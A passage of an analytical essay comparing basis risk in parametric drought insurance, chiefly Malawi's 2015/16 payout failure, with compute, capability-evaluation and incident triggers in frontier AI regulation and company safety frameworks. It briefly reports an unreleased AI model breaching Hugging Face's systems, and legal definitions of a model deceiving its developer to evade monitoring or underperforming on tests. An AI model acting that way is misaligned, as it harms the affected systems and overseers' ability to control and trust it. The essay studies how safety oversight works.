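# How far AI safety triggers diverge from the harms they stand for

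## Index insurance, its mismatch problem and the AI counterpart

Index insurance, also called parametric insurance, pays according to a measured quantity such as rainfall or wind speed, not the policyholder's actual loss. It is quick and cheap to run, but the measurement may not match the loss, a risk that insurers call basis risk. Artificial intelligence (AI) safety has a related problem. The harms of concern are rare, slow to appear or hard to observe, so companies, lawmakers and insurers attach consequences to things they can measure, such as the computing power used to train a model, its score on a test or a reported incident. A drought policy that Malawi bought in 2015 shows how far a measurement can diverge from the harm it stands for.

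### Malawi's drought policy

The government of Malawi paid about $4.7 million for insurance covering the 2015/16 growing season. The seller was the insurance arm of African Risk Capacity, an agency that the African Union set up in 2012 to help governments prepare for extreme weather. Payment depended on a computer model, Africa RiskView, rather than a count of hungry people. The model uses satellite rainfall data to estimate whether a chosen reference crop got the water it needed. If the crop fell short, the model combines the shortfall with fixed information about the local population's vulnerability to estimate how many people are affected, then converts that number into the cost of helping them. According to *The wrong model for resilience*, a critical study by Reeves (2017) for the charity ActionAid, Malawi would receive money only if the model showed more than 1.39 million people affected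 and a response cost above $58.58 million. Even then, it would receive only a share of the excess, up to $30 million.

After the rains failed, the president declared a state of emergency in April 2016. In May, a national committee working with United Nations agencies found that about 6.5 million people, in 24 of the country's 28 districts, would need food aid. The Africa RiskView model estimated 20,594 people, all in two central districts, while the committee's field studies found the worst conditions in the south. The government had counted on quick money from the policy but received no payout. By July, it estimated the cost of its response at $395 million.

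African Risk Capacity then sent investigators, who surveyed households together with researchers from a Malawian agricultural university. African Risk Capacity (2016) reported that the satellite rainfall data were sound and matched measurements on the ground, but that the model assumed the wrong crop. It assumed maize that takes 120 to 140 days to grow, while many farmers had switched to varieties that take 90. If a dry spell hits a short-cycle plant in the wrong weeks, the plant has no time to recover when rain returns. Correcting this one input raised the estimate almost a hundredfold, to 2 million people. The insurer amended the policy and agreed to pay $8.1 million, which arrived in January 2017 and covered about 2% of the estimated response cost.

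ActionAid's verdict was "too little, too late". Reeves called the model a "black box" that few people outside the scheme could check. Besides the maize, he complained that the model left out the lingering effects of earlier bad harvests and the rise in food prices, and that the insurer had no set procedure for reviewing a refusal and no reserve fund for droughts that the model missed. African Risk Capacity denied that anyone had negotiated the payout. It said the payout resulted from correcting wrong data, a change that the insurance company's members, including the insured governments, had approved unanimously. The agency added that it had never offered the policy as a replacement for humanitarian aid.

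Both sides accept that the maize assumption was wrong, but they disagree about how much it excuses. The insurer says that the model worked and an input failed. That is fair as engineering, but it is less use to a government that bought the model and its inputs as one product. The corrected figure also deserves some caution, because the investigators already knew how many people were hungry when they looked for the error. At 2 million, it is still well below the committee's 6.5 million, though the two figures do not count quite the same thing. The committee counted everyone who would run short of food, while the model counted only people affected by that season's rainfall. Robert Muir-Wood of the catastrophe-modelling firm RMS had a different objection, that changing the rules after the event gave other countries a precedent for the next missed payout.

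The insurer tightened its procedures. African Risk Capacity's *Planned Improvements in Quality Assurance and Control to Africa RiskView* (2017) describes a checklist for every input and a committee of outside experts for each country. Malawi later bought cover again and received $11.2 million for the 2024 drought, according to ABC News' *Malawi receives an insurance payout of $11.2 million for El Nino-linked drought*.

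### Why insurers use an index at all

Indemnity insurance is the older arrangement. It pays according to a dollar loss assessed by a claims adjuster, whereas index insurance pays according to a published measurement (Insurance Journal, 2025). In a country of smallholders, assessing losses means visiting a great many small fields. An insurer that pays on rainfall does not have to verify reported losses, and *Kriging Methods for Modelling Spatial Basis Risk in Weather Index Insurances* (2023) cites the lower administrative costs as a main attraction.

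An index also limits moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost. A farmer with indemnity cover may neglect a field and still collect, whereas rainfall cover pays the same however well the field is kept, so the farmer keeps the full incentive to look after it.

Speed is the selling point that has fared worst in practice. A measurement is available long before anyone can add up the damage, but payouts still need approval, and disputes about the index can use up the time saved. Ward, Hrdlickova and colleagues (2024), in *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity*, examined 16 drought payouts from 2020 to 2023. The median wait from the end of the season to payment was 116 days, or 68 days without the countries where the model's estimates had not matched losses on the ground. They traced five payouts through to the people in need, and only one produced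 help sooner than the traditional response to a comparable crisis. They recommended a standard, faster process for cases of basis risk. ActionAid had complained seven years earlier that there was none.

### Basis risk, missed harm and false alarm

Basis risk is the risk that the trigger and the harm do not occur together, or not in proportion. A trigger here is an index together with its threshold, the value at which something must happen, and it fires when the index crosses that value. In the simplest version, the payout and the loss each either happen or do not. *Managing Basis Risks in Weather Parametric Insurance* (2024) scores a payout without a loss as 1, a loss without a payout as −1, and both or neither as 0.

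The −1 case is a missed harm, which insurers call downside basis risk. Malawi's first result was a missed harm, as was Jamaica's in May 2017, when floods did an estimated $400 million of damage. By Muir-Wood's account, the Caribbean insurance pool's formula calculated a loss of $100 million, below the $200 million threshold, so Jamaica received nothing. The +1 case is a false alarm, or upside basis risk. For example, a rain gauge stays dry while a farm a few miles away gets rain, and the farmer is paid even though the harvest did not fail. In Malawi's second result, the trigger fired and there was a harm, but the payment was small relative to the harm. This fits neither type, which is why the definition has to include proportion.

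The two errors have equal and opposite scores, and Muir-Wood describes the argument that they cancel out. If the index has no bias, a policyholder who gets too little after one disaster will probably get too much after another. A business can rely on that average, but a minister with homeless citizens needs enough money after each disaster. The argument also doesn't apply to a disaster that happens only once. Moreover, the two errors fall on different people. The insurer bears the immediate cost of a false alarm, while a policyholder whose harm is missed has paid the premium and still bears the loss.

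Some missed harms are predictable from the way the index is built. For four years before 2015, Malawi hedged its maize crop with contracts tied to a national average of drought. Reeves reports that the contracts never paid out, because whenever one region was dry, enough rain fell elsewhere to keep the average above the payout threshold. Indemnity insurance also has gaps, since a policy may carry a deductible, a limit or an excluded peril, but Muir-Wood argues that index insurance almost inevitably has more.

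### The AI counterpart

Each part of Malawi's policy has an equivalent in the rules that companies and governments set for AI.

| Term | Malawi's policy | AI safety trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Index | People affected, as modelled from rainfall | Training compute, a test score or a reported incident |
| Threshold | 1.39 million people | A set amount of compute, a pass mark or a stated severity of incident |
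| Response | A payout of up to $30 million | Added safeguards, a report to a regulator or a delayed release |
| Harm | Hunger | Injury, loss or disaster that an AI system causes or helps someone to cause |

Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to make a model. Test scores come from capability evaluations, which test what a model can do when the testers prompt and equip it to do its best, and behaviour evaluations, which test what it tends to do in a given situation. The distinction matters because benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions behind many scores, developed as a way to compare and reward capability. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that safety benchmarks have a different purpose, which involves judging what is acceptable and considering the setting in which people use the system.

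The concepts of missed harm and false alarm apply directly to AI safety triggers. A missed harm occurs when a model below the compute threshold helps someone carry out a serious attack, and a false alarm occurs when a developer holds back a model because of a high score even though it would have hurt nobody.

The causes of mismatch in index insurance also apply to AI. Weather stations never cover the ground completely, so a farm's rainfall differs from the gauge's. In AI, the measurement is usually a test of the underlying model, while the harm comes from a product that another company has built on it. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) note in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that two systems built on one model can fail in radically different ways, depending on their guardrails, their prompts and where people deploy them. They consider benchmarks useful for comparing models and spotting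 trends, but much less useful for pricing a particular deployment. In the maize case, Malawi's rainfall figures were correct, but the index failed because farmers had changed what they grew. Similarly, a compute figure can be correct while better training methods change what a given amount of compute can achieve.

Very little published work makes this comparison directly. Trout and colleagues define basis risk in their glossary, under index insurance. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* when they compare ways of covering a failure at a major AI provider. They write that catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster occurs, would carry "high basis risk if trigger misses actual loss". They say no such bond exists yet, partly because an outage or the withdrawal of a faulty model may not track insured companies' losses.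 Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, give the subject one sentence, which uses the example of the CrowdStrike incident, a failure of ordinary security software. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, describe the same trade-off without using the term. They say a measurable trigger pays quickly but may not reliably indicate a catastrophe, while a court's award of damages is accurate but slow. All four works are about insuring AI. None of them applies the idea to a compute threshold or a capability score that is supposed to set off a safety measure, so the table above is an analogy that has to be justified case by case.

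### Where the comparison weakens

Much of the appeal of index insurance is that policyholders cannot influence the index, as a farmer cannot change the rain. Reeves, a critic of the product, grants that such a threshold is there to remove moral hazard. Malawi's policy did not fully meet this condition, since the government had helped to choose the crop assumption that caused its claim to fail. AI developers have more room for manipulation because they build the model being tested and often run the test themselves. Leung and colleagues similarly note that the failure of a widely used model, unlike a hurricane or a pandemic, has "no exogenous trigger and no obvious severity scale". Some influence over the score is desirable. A developer who makes a model safer should see its score improve, and Reti and Weil want developers with better safety practices to pay less for their cover. Influence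 is a problem when it changes the score without changing the danger.

Index insurance and AI triggers also differ in timing. Index insurance usually pays after the harm, or at least after the bad weather, whereas many AI triggers are meant to prevent the harm. Both have exceptions. AI incident reports come after the event, and African Risk Capacity has designed cover for Malawi and Zambia that pays when forecasts predict a drought, as the Feinstein International Center's *Anticipatory Insurance with African Risk Capacity* describes. The timing affects what can be learned from the outcome. An insurance payout doesn't change whether a drought happens, so even a payout on a forecast can be checked against the rain that later fell. But if a high score leads a developer to add safeguards and no attack follows, the safeguards may have worked or the model may never have been dangerous, and the absence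 of an attack doesn't show which.

Insurers already consider their weather records thin. Muir-Wood worried that the drought model behind Malawi's policy rested on 35 years of data and the Caribbean rainfall model on 14. The worst AI harms have no record because they have not happened. Malawi could challenge its result because a committee had gone into the districts and counted, but nobody can make that count for a catastrophe that has yet to occur. Even for the everyday failures that insurers now cover, Leung and colleagues found no AI insurance product with a published record of how its losses develop. Trout and colleagues propose to fill the gap with tests that simulate real use and show how often a system fails. This is a sensible way to set a first price, and the results describe the current system, which old claims would not. But there is no loss record to check the tests against.

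Lesser harms, however, are recorded. Leung and colleagues cite a companion study that matched their list of AI threats to 3,054 publicly documented incidents from 2024 to 2026. It found little relation between what insurers say they cover and what goes wrong. Seven products explicitly covered model drift, the gradual decline of a system as the world departs from its training data, but no incidents of it were recorded. Three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem. Incident counts show which harms occur, but not how often claims arise or how much a loss costs, and an insurer needs both to test a trigger.

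## The triggers used for frontier AI and what lies between each and the harm

Malawi's policy needed only one model to estimate hunger from rainfall. The path to harm is longer for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A developer uses computing power to train a model, which gives it capabilities and tendencies. The developer then deploys the model to customers or inside the company. If someone misuses it or it causes an accident, people may be hurt. Laws and company policies tie triggers to compute near the start of this chain, capability in the middle, and incidents at the end.

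### What each step leaves out

For language models, engineers usually estimate training compute as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. The formula has no term for the quality of the text, the training method or the tools that the finished model will have, though all of these affect what the model can do.

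Capability evaluations measure the next link directly, but they can underestimate what a model can do. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reviewed its own testing in 2024 and found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or prompting the model to reason step by step. It thought a large underestimate was unlikely. Even an accurate capability evaluation doesn't measure what a model tends to do. A model may be able to help design a pathogen but refuse every request to do so, while a less capable model may often work around its instructions.

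Models with identical test results can pose different risks depending on how they are deployed. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic based its biological judgement of the next generation on Mythos 5.1, so one set of test results covered two very different levels of exposure. Only vetted users could reach Mythos 5.1 directly, while Fable 5.1 was released generally with biological safeguards.

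The steps also don't always come in this order. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes how an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A trigger tied to public release would have come too late, since internal use of the model was enough to cause the breach.

The last two steps depend mostly on people outside the company. A user must want to do harm with the dangerous model. Anthropic points out that sophisticated users can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research, so even a developer watching the traffic may not recognise misuse. Many attempts will fail. Others would have succeeded without the model, so it is unclear how much of their harm to attribute to it.

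### Compute triggers in law

The European Union's AI Act sets the lowest threshold of the three main laws. Under Article 51, the authorities presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. To allow for errors in both directions, the Act lets a developer argue that a model above the threshold exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and lets the Commission designate one below it as posing such risk.

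California's threshold is ten times higher. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. The law covers a developer once it starts a run for which it intends to use that much computing power, so it can apply before the model exists. The developer must then publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents.

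Under a second test, a frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and send the state summaries of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.

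The New York State Legislature adopted the same compute and revenue tests when it amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the earlier version defined large developers by compute, and that the switch to revenue narrowed the group.

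Revenue is a fair guide to which companies can afford the paperwork, but it has little to do with danger, so a small laboratory with a dangerous model escapes the heavier duties. California's lawmakers acknowledged in their findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary. California and New York both require every frontier developer to report incidents, but only large developers face civil penalties for failing to report. These penalties reach $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York.

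By January 2027 and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions. The Legislature directed it to favour simpler tests that developers can apply earlier and outsiders can verify. The department must also consider scientific evidence and other governments' thresholds, with the aim of keeping the definition focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The list of factors does not include how well the threshold tracks harm, which is what an insurer would check first when reviewing a rainfall index.

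### The dispute over compute thresholds

Sara Hooker, then head of the research laboratory Cohere For AI, criticized these thresholds before either state law passed. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argued that compute thresholds as governments had designed them were shortsighted and likely to fail. Small models had repeatedly beaten much larger predecessors. Better data and techniques applied after training, such as step-by-step reasoning and access to tools, improved models without adding much to the compute count. Hooker concluded that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too quickly to support a fixed threshold. She recommended adjusting thresholds to the models being released and combining them with other measures of risk.

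Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute as a first filter the same year in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They agreed that it is an imperfect proxy for risk and should not determine safeguards alone. They favored it as a filter because it correlates with capability, developers can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders can check it. They argued that exceeding a compute threshold should lead to notification and testing, and that the choice of safeguards should then depend on the test results.

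Much of this disagreement is about what should happen when a model meets the trigger, rather than about the index itself. If the model only faces notification and some tests, a false alarm does little harm, and Hooker's examples of large but unimpressive models are a much weaker objection. Her examples of small but capable models are harder to answer, because a model that passes through the filter isn't checked again.

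Reasoning models have since made those examples more important. OpenAI trained o1, released in September 2024, with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and its results improved when it worked longer on a problem. Its abilities depended partly on compute used in later training and when the model ran, while the usual formula covered only the original training run. SB 53 and RAISE explicitly count compute used for reinforcement learning, and the EU's recitals count compute used to enhance a model before deployment. None of the three counts compute used when the model runs. A training threshold could hardly do so, since users decide how much to use after the model is finished.

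DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, provides a worked example. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion of its adjustable values for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

which is about a third of the EU's line and a thirtieth of California's. DeepSeek then built a reasoning model, R1, on top of V3 for a small fraction of the original cost, and reported results close to o1's in mathematics and coding. Even the ranking of models by compute can fail. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which it outperformed.

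Even without reasoning models, better training methods would let increasingly capable models stay under a fixed threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which methods become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and about 3.7 × 10^24 in three, the last of which is well below the EU's threshold.

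Anthropic once dealt with this by adjusting the index. Its 2024 policy called for a full assessment when a model's effective compute, which also counts gains from better methods, had grown fourfold, or when six months of later improvements had accumulated. The policy used compute as a first filter, much as Heim and Koessler proposed, with a correction that addressed one of Hooker's objections. The correction makes the index harder for outsiders to check, because they can count chips and hours far more easily than they can measure the efficiency of a secret training method.

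Evidence since 2024 suggests that compute is still a reasonable way to find the companies at the frontier, because they combine the best methods with the largest training runs, but that it is getting worse at identifying every model with a given dangerous capability. Heim and Koessler expected regulators to update their thresholds and add other metrics, so the two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest.

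### Capability triggers in company frameworks

The three leading American developers' frameworks base safeguards on what a model can do. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since July 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then deploy, weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic's planned safeguards for such a model include automated filters on requests and answers, controls on who may bypass them, rewards for people who find flaws, and security against theft of the model.

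The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A model reaches this threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that such a weapon would otherwise require, meaning the expertise of one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic would then extend the same protections to a wider range of uses and advise policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats.

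OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the High biological and chemical threshold if it offers novices with basic relevant training "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that lets them create known threats. The baseline is someone with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability could open new ones. The framework requires safeguards before deployment at High, and also during development at Critical. According to Axios, OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026.

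Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, places the first level for weapons of mass destruction at a model that gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The main response is a safety case review before launch, in which a detailed analysis shows how the company has reduced the risk to a manageable level (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). Version 3.1, from April 2026, added Tracked Capability Levels for less extreme risks. These trigger proportionate assessment and mitigation before a model reaches a critical level (*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*).

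All three thresholds describe what a person could do with the model's help, and unlike Malawi's contract, none gives a number. The company writes the threshold, chooses tests that seem relevant, and judges whether the results match the description. This matters for basis risk because two competent teams could run the same tests and disagree about whether the model has crossed the threshold.

Anthropic has moved furthest from fixed tests. In 2024 it stopped specifying evaluations in advance because such tests "may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative", problems that correspond to the two errors in index insurance. It now wants developers to make a strong argument for safety, and since version 3.0 of its policy it has also preferred this to a fixed list of controls for future models. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

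Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology when explaining version 3.0. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, which also gave an ambiguous result. By the time such trials finish, more powerful models are available. There is separate evidence on whether high scores predict what people can do in a laboratory.

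It has since become less clear whether models cross the higher threshold, CB-2, as well. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 did not, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It added protections anyway. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* finds a similar decision in 2025, when Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 without being sure that the model required them. The evidence is also hard for outsiders to check. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that the determination for the next model rested mostly on exercises with human participants, in which the model failed to give good strategic judgement or expert-level ideas.

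OpenAI treated uncertainty similarly in August 2026. Its Critical threshold for cybersecurity covers a model that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule this out for Astra, then an unreleased model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. The response therefore began when OpenAI could no longer show that the model was below the threshold, which makes a missed harm less likely but a false alarm more likely.

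These frameworks began as voluntary, but SB 53 and RAISE require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a company can face a penalty for ignoring a trigger it wrote itself. Anthropic and OpenAI have responded by publishing separate documents for legal purposes. OpenAI (2026) says its Frontier Governance Framework describes how its practices meet the Californian and European rules, and it keeps the Preparedness Framework for commitments that go beyond them. Anthropic has a similar compliance framework, and its main policy does not use SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. To find out whether a threshold binds either company, a reader has to check which document contains it.

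### Incident triggers

SB 53 and RAISE define a critical safety incident in the same four ways:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the values it learned in training), changes them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

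A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evade control. Information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form does not count.

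Only the deception category can trigger a report before anyone is hurt or property is damaged. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would have nothing to report under the theft category until somebody was injured. Late amendments to SB 53 limited some categories to incidents that result in harm, according to the California State Assembly. New York's original law covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, and Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* lists unauthorised access to the weights and a critical failure of controls among its examples. The amendment removed these events, which moved New York's trigger closer to the harm. Companies will have fewer trivial events to report, but the state will also lose many of its early warnings.

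The breach at Hugging Face shows how narrow the definition is. If an event like that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage, the developer has to report it only if the model also deceived the developer outside a test designed to provoke deception. Many people would call a break-in by an unreleased AI model a serious safety incident regardless of whether it met these conditions.

California gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. New York gives it 72 hours, starting when it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it cannot extend the deadline by putting off its conclusion. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both laws require the developer to warn a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

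### Why the earlier trigger is usually the looser one

| Type | Earliness | Cost | Verifiability | Closeness to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training starts | Very low | Good: outsiders can compare it with records of chips and computing time | Distant |
| Capability evaluation | During development or before release | Low for quick tests, high for laboratory trials | Limited: outsiders need access to the model and expert judgement | Intermediate |
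| Incident report | Usually after someone is hurt | Low to file, after the harm itself | Mixed: injuries are visible, but the model's part in them may appear only in the developer's records | Closest |

No type does well in every column. Information theory offers a reason for the trade-off between the first column and the last. Suppose that each stage of the chain affects later stages only through the next one, so that compute affects harm only by way of capability. The data processing inequality then states that

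I(compute; harm) ≤ I(capability; harm)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Each further step can lose information about the starting point but cannot restore it.

Compute can be weakly correlated with harm even if each of the five steps between them is a fairly strong link. If the steps are linear, each adds its own independent noise, and each stage has a correlation of 0.8 with the next, then the correlation with harm is 0.8 for misuse, the stage just before it, but only 0.8^5, or about 0.33, for compute. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

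The rule has exceptions because the inequality applies to capability itself, while a trigger uses a measurement of capability. Developers can count compute almost exactly, but a test may be badly designed or the model may underperform on it. A poor test can therefore be a worse guide to harm than a good compute count, even though the test comes later in the chain. Incident reports are also unreliable if developers overlook incidents or interpret the definition narrowly.

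Safeguards are also meant to weaken the link between high scores and harm. If they work, a high score should stop predicting harm, so a weak correlation in later data does not by itself discredit an early index.

### Preset triggers and case-by-case judgement

The US government intervened in June 2026 without using any of these triggers. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9 and suspended access to it and Mythos 5 three days later, after a US export-control directive (Bike4Mind, *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*). The directive came from the Commerce Department, and the models returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A June executive order had called for a voluntary framework giving the government early access to leading models and had disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare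 concluded that the outcome was a licensing system in practice.

None of the preset triggers would have produced this result. SB 53 ties publication and reporting duties to a compute threshold but gives no power to withdraw a model. Anthropic had judged the models below its higher biological threshold but had applied safeguards anyway. The Commerce Department instead decided separately on two particular products.

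This kind of discretion lets an official consider evidence that nobody thought to write into a rule, including secret intelligence about who might misuse a model, and act before a legislature updates a threshold. Because there is no fixed threshold, a developer also can't tune its model to stay just below one. Claims adjusters are a partial equivalent in insurance, but they inspect a loss after it happens, while an official who stops a release is judging a harm that has not happened.

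This flexibility makes it harder for developers to predict when the government will act. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, so companies could not learn from it what might prompt another order. They cannot prepare safeguards for an unknown standard, and an official can act for reasons unrelated to safety without having to show that a model exceeded any threshold.

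Discretionary decisions are also hard to evaluate afterwards. Malawi's contract stated what should have produced a payout, so investigators knew where to look for the error. But without a published account of which harm officials expected and which evidence would have changed their minds, outsiders cannot tell whether the 19-day suspension was a false alarm or a justified precaution.

Triggers for frontier AI differ in how much they leave to judgement. Compute thresholds leave the least, though the EU's version still lets the Commission add or exempt models. Company frameworks describe the danger in advance and leave the verdict to the company. The Commerce Department's June order publicly fixed neither the description nor the verdict. Anthropic's experience shows why pressure to rely on judgement is likely to continue. In February 2026 it said it already needed assessments "more subjective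 than we would like" to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research. It had committed to publishing a report on the risk of sabotage whether or not its models crossed that threshold. Such a report still relies on judgement, but it opens the reasoning to outside criticism, which the June order did not.

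## The four combinations of trigger and harm

A trigger either fires or doesn't, and the harm it stands for either happens or doesn't. Two of the four combinations are missed harms, where the harm happens but the trigger doesn't fire, and false alarms, where the trigger fires but the harm doesn't happen. How often each combination occurs determines how informative the trigger is and whether people would be better off without it.

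### Clarke's table

The standard treatment of the four combinations comes from research on why so few farmers buy rainfall insurance. The great majority of households in two Indian states named rainfall as their most important risk, yet only 5% to 10% bought the insurance when researchers offered it, and demand was lowest among the most cautious. Other economists attributed the low demand to distrust, poor understanding or a shortage of cash. Clarke (2011), in *A Theory of Rational Demand for Index Insurance*, argued that even a well-informed farmer might refuse it.

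His model starts with three probabilities: p that harm occurs, q that the trigger fires, and r that harm occurs without the trigger firing. The probabilities of the other three combinations of trigger and harm follow by subtraction.

| | Trigger silent | Trigger fires | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 1 − q − r | q + r − p (false alarm) | 1 − p |
| Harm | r (missed harm) | p − r (hit) | p |
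| Total | 1 − q | q | 1 |

Harm occurs with probability p, and r is the probability that harm occurs but the trigger doesn't fire, so hits have probability p − r. The trigger fires with probability q, so false alarms have probability q − (p − r). If p and q stay fixed, misses and false alarms rise together, because each payout that fails to reach someone with a loss goes to someone without one. If the trigger fires less often than harm occurs, it must miss some harm, so r is at least p − q.

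To see when the trigger carries any information, imagine that the insurer throws away the rain gauge and rolls dice, fixed so that they pay out equally often. The dice have nothing to do with the harvest, so the probability of a loss without a payout is simply p × (1 − q). If p is 10% and q is 20%, that comes to 8%. A gauge with an r of 8% is no better than the dice. If its r is higher, a payout is actually a sign that the harvest was fine. Only when

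r < p(1 − q)

does a payout make a loss more likely than it seemed before.

How far r falls below that limit also matters. Statisticians use a ratio called lift, the probability of harm once the trigger has fired divided by the probability of harm in general. In Clarke's symbols, it is (p − r)/(pq). Dice have a lift of 1. A gauge that brings r down to 4% in the example has a lift of 3, so a loss is three times as likely as usual when the gauge triggers a payout.

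### Nine years of Indian harvests

Real data for the table are scarce. Morsink, Clarke and Mapfumo (2016) provide some in *How to Measure Whether Index Insurance Provides Reliable Protection*, drawn from India's Weather Based Crop Insurance Scheme, a subsidised public programme that covered 9 million farmers. For 270 of the scheme's policies from one state, they compared the local harvest in each year from 1999 to 2007 with what the policy would have paid on that year's weather, for a total of 2,430 observations.

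A year counted as bad if the harvest was at most 30% of the local average, and a payment counted as significant if it exceeded the full commercial premium.

| | No significant payment | Significant payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good year | 1,481 | 801 | 2,282 |
| Bad year | 75 | 73 | 148 |
| Total | 1,556 | 874 | 2,430 |

Three rates come out of this table, and they answer different questions:

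- The hit rate is 73/148, or 49%. In about half of the bad years, the policy made a significant payment.
- The false-alarm rate is 801/2,282, or 35%. This is the share of good years that brought one anyway.
- The share of significant payments that met a bad year is 73/874, or 8%.

The policies narrowly pass Clarke's test. With p at 6.1% and q at 36.0%, the limit p(1 − q) is 3.9%, and r is 3.1%. A random trigger that paid equally often would have paid in about 53 of the 148 bad years, while the rainfall index paid in 73, a lift of about 1.4.

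The definitions explain some of this poor result. A harvest at 35% of average counts as a good year, although most farmers would call it a disaster, so some of the 801 payments surely reached people in trouble. Bad years also include those caused by pests or disease, which a weather policy was not meant to cover. Morsink and colleagues want insurers to report mismatch separately for the insured peril and for all production losses, but the Indian data allow only the second.

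Another estimate used a statistical method to calculate the chance of any payment, however small, at each level of harvest. By that measure, 33% of bad years went unpaid instead of 51%. But the harvest figures are averages for whole subdistricts, so they don't show when one farmer's field fails while the neighbours do well. The mismatch is therefore probably worse for individuals.

### Why the most cautious buyer refuses

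In one of Clarke's examples, p and q are 1/3, r is 1/9, and the farmer's wealth is one and a half times the possible loss. A farmer with $135, for instance, could lose $90. A full-cover policy priced to equal its expected claims would cost a third of $90, or $30.

| Combination | Probability | Wealth uninsured | Wealth insured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, no payout | 1/9 | $45 | $15 |
| Loss, payout | 2/9 | $45 | $105 |
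| No loss, no payout | 5/9 | $135 | $105 |
| No loss, payout | 1/9 | $135 | $195 |

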